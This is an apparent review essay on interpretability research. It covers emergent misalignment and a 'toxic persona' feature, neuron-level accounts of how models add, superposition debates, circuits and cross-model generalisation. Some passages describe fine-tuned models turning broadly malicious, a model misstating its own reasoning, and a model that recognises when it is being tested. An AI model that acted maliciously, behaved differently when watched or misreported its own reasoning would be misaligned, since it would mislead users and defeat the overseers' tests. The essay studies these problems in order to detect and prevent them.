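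Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with bad advice on many subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery. To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and chose 1,000 candidates, mainly by how much their activation had risen. They then added each candidate to the original model's activations, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

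The most powerful of the ten represents what Wang and colleagues call a toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Both results are much better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. The subtraction is the stronger evidence because it acts on the misaligned models themselves.

The feature helps to explain why lessons about cars affect answers about money. Wang and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's original training, so the model probably represented malicious characters before fine-tuning, which strengthened that representation instead of building a separate habit for each subject. They also rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers, and this too caused broad misalignment, although a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer.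 They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues later found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one, which resembles the simplicity bias in smaller networks.

The persona feature is a less impressive example of prediction. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by reading a model's answers, and Wang and colleagues found the feature by comparing the original model with models that were already misaligned. Among the models they analysed, the feature's activation distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, even on a single prompt. They also report that the feature sometimes revealed that a training procedure would cause misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did. That would be useful as an early warning during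 training, but it doesn't forecast what fine-tuning will do from the original model and the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to such a forecast. They recorded how models with 32 billion weights represented test questions before fine-tuning, and used this to predict how well aligned the answer to each question would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation between questions. However, they fitted the method to scores from the fine-tuned models, so it predicts which questions will get the least aligned answers once a model has become misaligned, but not whether the model will become misaligned. The same original model also gave different results after training on different datasets, so its state before fine-tuning isn't enough to predict the outcome.

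A model's good behaviour before fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict its behaviour afterwards either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose original training data portrayed AI in different ways. Some were much less misaligned than others before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets.

It is also unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and mainly in models with more than 200 billion weights. The models usually learned the narrow task first, so stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90 per cent of task performance. If that holds generally, an explanation based only on a persona is incomplete, because it doesn't account for why models learn the narrow task first or why many never become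 broadly misaligned.

Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that reported misalignment rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. They tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets for eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. So even if a feature predicted the overall rate perfectly, we might still not know what a model would do.

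Some evidence suggests that the mechanism is shared between datasets. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The researchers copied the outputs of individual attention heads from each fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards misalignment. Three of the five most influential heads were in the same places in every fine-tuned model. Checking those places in the next fine-tuned model would test whether the finding predicts anything.

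### A competition to predict robustness

In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a competition that sets a test of this kind, with answers that entrants cannot see. The competition is meant to find out which correct answers to olympiad mathematics problems come from reliable reasoning. An entrant's program receives a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change, such as renaming the variables or adding irrelevant information. The program must predict whether the model will still succeed on most of the changed versions.

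The organisers planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the final test, with at least eight models. Mathematicians wrote each solution as a short program so the organisers could generate many versions of a problem with known answers. In early trials, GPT-5.2 solved one problem every time in its original wording, but only 60 per cent of the time after rephrasing.

Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion weights. A classifier that used the model's activations at the last token was right 58 per cent of the time, and a method based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time. The scores varied by 8 to 10 percentage points between subsets of the data, so the difference between the methods is uncertain. The organisers scheduled the final results for 1 December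 2026.

The rules allow entrants to use output probabilities and other statistics that do not require access to a model's internals. A high score would therefore show that someone can predict when a model's reasoning will fail. To know whether looking inside the model had helped, we would have to compare that score with the score of the best method that uses only outputs.

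## How much of a large language model has been explained

Three groups of researchers have studied how large language models add ordinary numbers. Addition is a good test case because there is already a nearly complete account of how small networks add modulo p. It shows how well the same methods work on models with billions of weights, which learned arithmetic from text along with many other skills.

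### Three accounts of addition

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models. They trained a second network, related to a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's hidden units from 30 million features. For a single prompt, they could record which features were active and calculate how much each one contributed to later features and to the answer. They drew these contributions as an attribution graph, dropped the weak ones and grouped similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the second network, they treated it as a hypothesis about Haiku and tested parts of it by intervening on Haiku itself.

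For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other found its last digit from stored facts about pairs of digits, for example that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. If the estimate places the answer between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range with the right last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying, which doesn't match the graph.

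The sum 36 + 59 probably occurs somewhere in the training text, so a right answer is weak evidence of generalisation. The same last-digit features were also active in texts that contained no explicit sum, which is stronger evidence. One of these features helped to predict the year a journal's 36th volume appeared, which required adding 36 to 1959.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described addition differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied several open models, focusing on Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights. They used activation patching to find the parts that mattered for arithmetic, then examined individual neurons (hidden units) within them. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, accounted for most of the model's performance on arithmetic. The researchers matched about nine in ten of these neurons to a simple rule, such as responding when one of the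 numbers falls in a certain range or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule.

Suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 90 to 99, another to every multiple of 5 and a third to every odd number. Then 95 gets three points and no other answer gets more than two. Nikankin and colleagues call such a combination of neurons a "bag of heuristics" and report that it explains most of the model's accuracy on their arithmetic prompts.

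In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found something closer to the clock algorithm. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all the sums of two numbers below 100. The models represented each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, six tenths of a turn plus nine tenths makes one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5, the last digit of 95. The circle of period 100 gives 95, and the straight line helps distinguish it from 195, which has the same position on that circle.

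When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' activations with points on the fitted helix, the models kept much of their ability to add. The fit was weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, although that model was the most accurate of the three, getting 98 per cent of sums right. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't establish exactly how the models compute the sum's position from the positions of the two numbers, the same step that caused the long dispute about small networks.

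These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. For example, a wave of period 10 that peaks at answers ending in 5 has the value 1 there and 0.81 at answers ending in 4 or 6, so a neuron that responds only when the wave is above 0.9 follows the rule "the answer ends in 5". A researcher could describe that neuron as a heuristic, a wave or an entry in Haiku's last-digit path.

The two accounts mainly disagree about whether the model ever forms a single representation of the sum. On the trigonometric account, middle layers build a point that represents the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. A bag of heuristics needs no such stage, because many neurons contribute to the answer separately. The trigonometric account therefore predicts that if researchers moved the point in Llama 3.1 8B from 95 to 96, the contributions of the later neurons would change together. The two accounts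 also predict different mistakes, since a bag of heuristics should fail on sums where too few of the rules overlap.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they think even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of work.

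Some of the gaps come from the method. The second network doesn't reproduce the hidden units perfectly, so the graph has to include the remaining error as nodes that nobody can interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, a model rebuilt only from such features predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The graphs also take attention patterns as given. If a head moves information about 59 to the end of the prompt, the graph includes the information but doesn't explain why the head attended to 59. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even if their inactivity affected the answer.

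Each graph covers one prompt. To explain how Haiku adds in general, Lindsey and colleagues had to combine graphs with plots of the features' activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They don't claim that the mechanisms they found are the only ones the model uses for these tasks.

### Does each neuron have one job?

These methods are all based on the belief that neurons are a poor place to look for explanations, because a network with more features than neurons packs unrelated features into the same neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped establish this view but later argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis.

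Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, but not to a snail's shell, and round shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share.

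Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new functions related to its earlier ones as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If superposition were responsible, the combination of functions would be more or less arbitrary, and knowing one would give no clue to the others.

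He also worked on OpenAI's 2023 attempt to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which produced much lower figures than his audits. In that study, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers scored each description by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations.

| Model and year | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons, out of 307,200, with descriptions that predicted their activations well | 1.7% |
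| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The Hindustan Times reported the two figures for GPT-2 XL. A pole is one side of a neuron, its positive or its negative activations. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, about another 7 per cent of poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He calls this audit preliminary. Counting poles separately makes the standard easier to meet, because a neuron with one job when positive and a different job when negative counts as two successes.

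A random sample of 500 gives the true share in GPT-2 XL to within about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent. But the criterion also changed. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the work but pointed out that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. Those two figures also come from different models.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still seem to him to have more than one. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The "iy" neuron illustrates the problem, because someone told that it detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself".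 The neuron's history makes the combination understandable, but a description that predicts its activity still has to mention both.

With enough imagination, we can find something in common between almost any two things. The V-shape description is better than a similarity like that because it excludes round objects, so pictures we didn't use to form it could prove it wrong.

Cammarata also reports that almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable at first, but that 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. This is good evidence for Cammarata's explanation that the architecture, not a shortage of neurons, had made the layer hard to interpret. However, the improved network is a different network, and the original layer is still as hard to interpret as before.

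*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion that Goodfire published on 10 November, claims that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. The researchers examine the small circuits a neuron takes part in and group these into modes. A neuron may have a single mode, one dominant mode or several. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare mode for tornadoes. AI agents write the descriptions, which are tested partly by using them to predict when a neuron will be active and to write new inputs that activate it. These tests are stricter than asking whether a list of examples seems to have a theme. The researchers also compare neurons with random directions in the model's activations, which is a useful control because autoencoders had scored well on untrained networks.

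Support from outside the company came two weeks later in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It examined both what makes neurons active and what they add to a model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raises the score of "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron mixes computer security with the Bible if judged by its inputs but has one job if judged by its output, so researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about how many jobs it has.

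### From labelled neurons to explained behaviour

Even a correct label for every neuron wouldn't explain how the model combines the neurons' outputs. Suppose one neuron detects grass and another detects sky. A later neuron could respond to either, only to both together, or to exactly one of them, depending on the weights in between. So two networks with identical labels could give different outputs for the same photograph. There are nearly 500,000 possible pairs among 1,000 labelled neurons, not counting larger groups.

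Nanda makes a similar objection with a deliberately absurd example. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and neither label would reveal this. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, since a person can know nearly every word in a physics textbook without understanding the physics.

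Cammarata replies that each neuron we understand restricts what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so explaining a whole network may be easier than extracting one vague concept such as deception. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea highly speculative. The comparison still assumes that the first explanations are right. If labels are so loose that they fit their neighbours too easily, a wrong label will not conflict with the others.

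Neuron circuits come closer to an explanation than labels do. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B produce a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers", the model should continue with "like", and after "The athlete that the manager", with "likes". They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the right verb's lead over the wrong one, kept the highest-scoring neurons and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average.

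Their faithfulness score is a ratio of leads, like the one for indirect object identification, but they first subtract a baseline from both leads. The baseline is the lead that remains when every neuron is set to its average activation. If the baseline is 1 point, and the lead is 5 in the full model and 4.8 with only the circuit, the score is 3.8 divided by 4, or 0.95. In a second test they ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the score down to zero. This test guards against the backups that make ablation misleading. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which makes the circuit about as small as those built from autoencoder features.

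Earlier comparisons made neurons seem much worse than autoencoder features, partly because researchers measured a layer's output after its weights had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap. Using neurons also avoids the error that an autoencoder always introduces, because neurons are already part of the model.

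The 200 neurons control the choice of verb, but listing them doesn't explain how they detect the subject or ignore a distracting noun. The sentences came from four templates. The attention heads also kept running normally, so the circuit explains the behaviour only together with the attention heads. If Cammarata's figure of 2 to 4 per cent applied to this circuit, 4 to 8 of its neurons would also be unexplained. Arora and colleagues got closer to a mechanism in a second task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

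Facts are harder to localise. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. Each neuron's contribution may be understandable on its own, but the explanation of a single fact is still a long list of contributions.

### Whether a short description can be true of a large model

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think such lists are unavoidable. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that researchers want a description detailed enough to be true of a huge model and short enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far simpler.

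A one-kilobyte paragraph has about 8,000 bits, so there are at most about $2^{8000}$ such paragraphs. A terabyte of weights has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Even if enormous numbers of settings compute the same function, paragraphs of that length can single out only a tiny fraction of the functions such a model might compute.

Training does not pick a function at random, and a network's weights can take up far more space than the rule they carry out. The modular addition network has more than 200,000 weights, yet a formula and five frequencies account for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. The size of the weight file is therefore only an upper limit on the length of the explanation. The explanation of a language model must still be long, because the model has stored an enormous number of separate facts, such as the names of the state capitals, that no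 general rule generates.

An explanation may not need to repeat those facts. One sentence can explain how to find a number in a telephone directory, even though the directory itself can't be compressed into a paragraph. Haiku's last-digit table has only 100 possible entries, and it applies to numbers of any length. A short account of one mechanism can be true even if no short account covers the whole model. One person doesn't have to hold the entire explanation in mind either, just as one biologist doesn't have to know everything about a cell. Cammarata expects AI agents to do much of the mapping, and the Alignment Research Center accepts explanations that no human could follow.

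Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about edge cases is harder to answer. They point out that compression discards exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months finding components involved in answering multiple-choice questions. These components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The simplified bracket networks failed in a similar way on unfamiliar strings. An account of 99 per cent of a model's behaviour could be a great scientific achievement and still miss an input that matters for safety.

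They recommend starting from higher-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast weather without following every molecule. Their preferred method, representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. This may well be more practical, but the argument about edge cases still applies, because reducing honesty to one pattern across thousands of neurons also discards exceptions.

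### Full explanations and useful ones

Disappointment with sparse autoencoders has divided researchers over what to aim for. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how early hopes faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams analysed the same model and found different features. A feature that seemed to represent "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. In March 2025, Google DeepMind reduced its work on autoencoders after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

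*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the two camps pragmatic and ambitious. Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind made the pragmatic case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which proposes starting from a problem that matters for safety, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest method first. One of their examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Researchers suppressed the internal representations connected with that recognition and checked whether the model behaved worse. They didn't need to know how the rest of the model works to do this.

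Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the other aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He still wants to understand networks fully, and he has worked on training sparse ones whose circuits are easier to trace. Full understanding is attractive because someone who knows why a fix works can better predict when it will stop working. Test results alone don't show when that will happen, and as Joshi and colleagues warned, methods that do well on a test task can fail elsewhere.

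Even supporters of the ambitious aim have doubted that it is possible. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who led the work on InceptionV1 and is now at Anthropic, as saying that a large part of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If so, it matters which claims people want to make. Partial explanations are enough to show that a model has a mechanism for deceiving users, because a researcher needs to find only one. The pragmatists can therefore make real progress on claims of this kind. Showing that a model has no such mechanism would require accounting for everything it could do, including what combinations of well-labelled neurons do on rare inputs. That needs something close to the ambitious programme, and nobody has come near it for a large model.

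### From one model to another

An explanation of one model would be more useful if it also held for others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out that researchers make claims about language models in general after studying a few, without saying which population of models those few represent. It is also unclear when mechanisms in two different models count as the same. Attention heads within a layer have no natural order, so we have no reason to expect the first head in one network to match the first head in another.

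Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

- Functional: they do the same job, wherever they are.
- Positional: they occupy similar places, such as halfway through the layers.
- Developmental: they form at similar points in training.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way, as an induction head does with the earlier head that marks each token's predecessor.
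- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the weights, like the separate basins of the BERT networks that relied on word overlap and those that didn't.

He tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random seeds for each. He measured the heads' attention on ten English stories at 16 points in training. In nearly every network, such heads began to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's attention. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and more fully. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between models of different sizes.

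All the networks came from one family and were trained on the same data, so this is the easiest case for a finding to generalise from one network to another. Trott also measured where the heads attend. That attention pattern is necessary for the proposed function, but it doesn't prove that the heads perform it.

Individual neurons seem to be less consistent across networks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights, and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had a close match in the other models, judged by their activity on 100 million tokens. This need not contradict Cammarata, because two networks could divide the same concepts differently even if every neuron had one main function. But labels for one network's neurons would then be of little use for another's, and researchers would have to label each new model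 afresh.

For addition, the best evidence is functional. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices in all three models they studied, and Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in several. Nikankin and colleagues also provide some developmental evidence. They followed one model through training and found that heuristics were the main source of its accuracy from early on. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be the same mechanism, but Anthropic has not released that model's weights, so outside researchers can't look for the helix in it.
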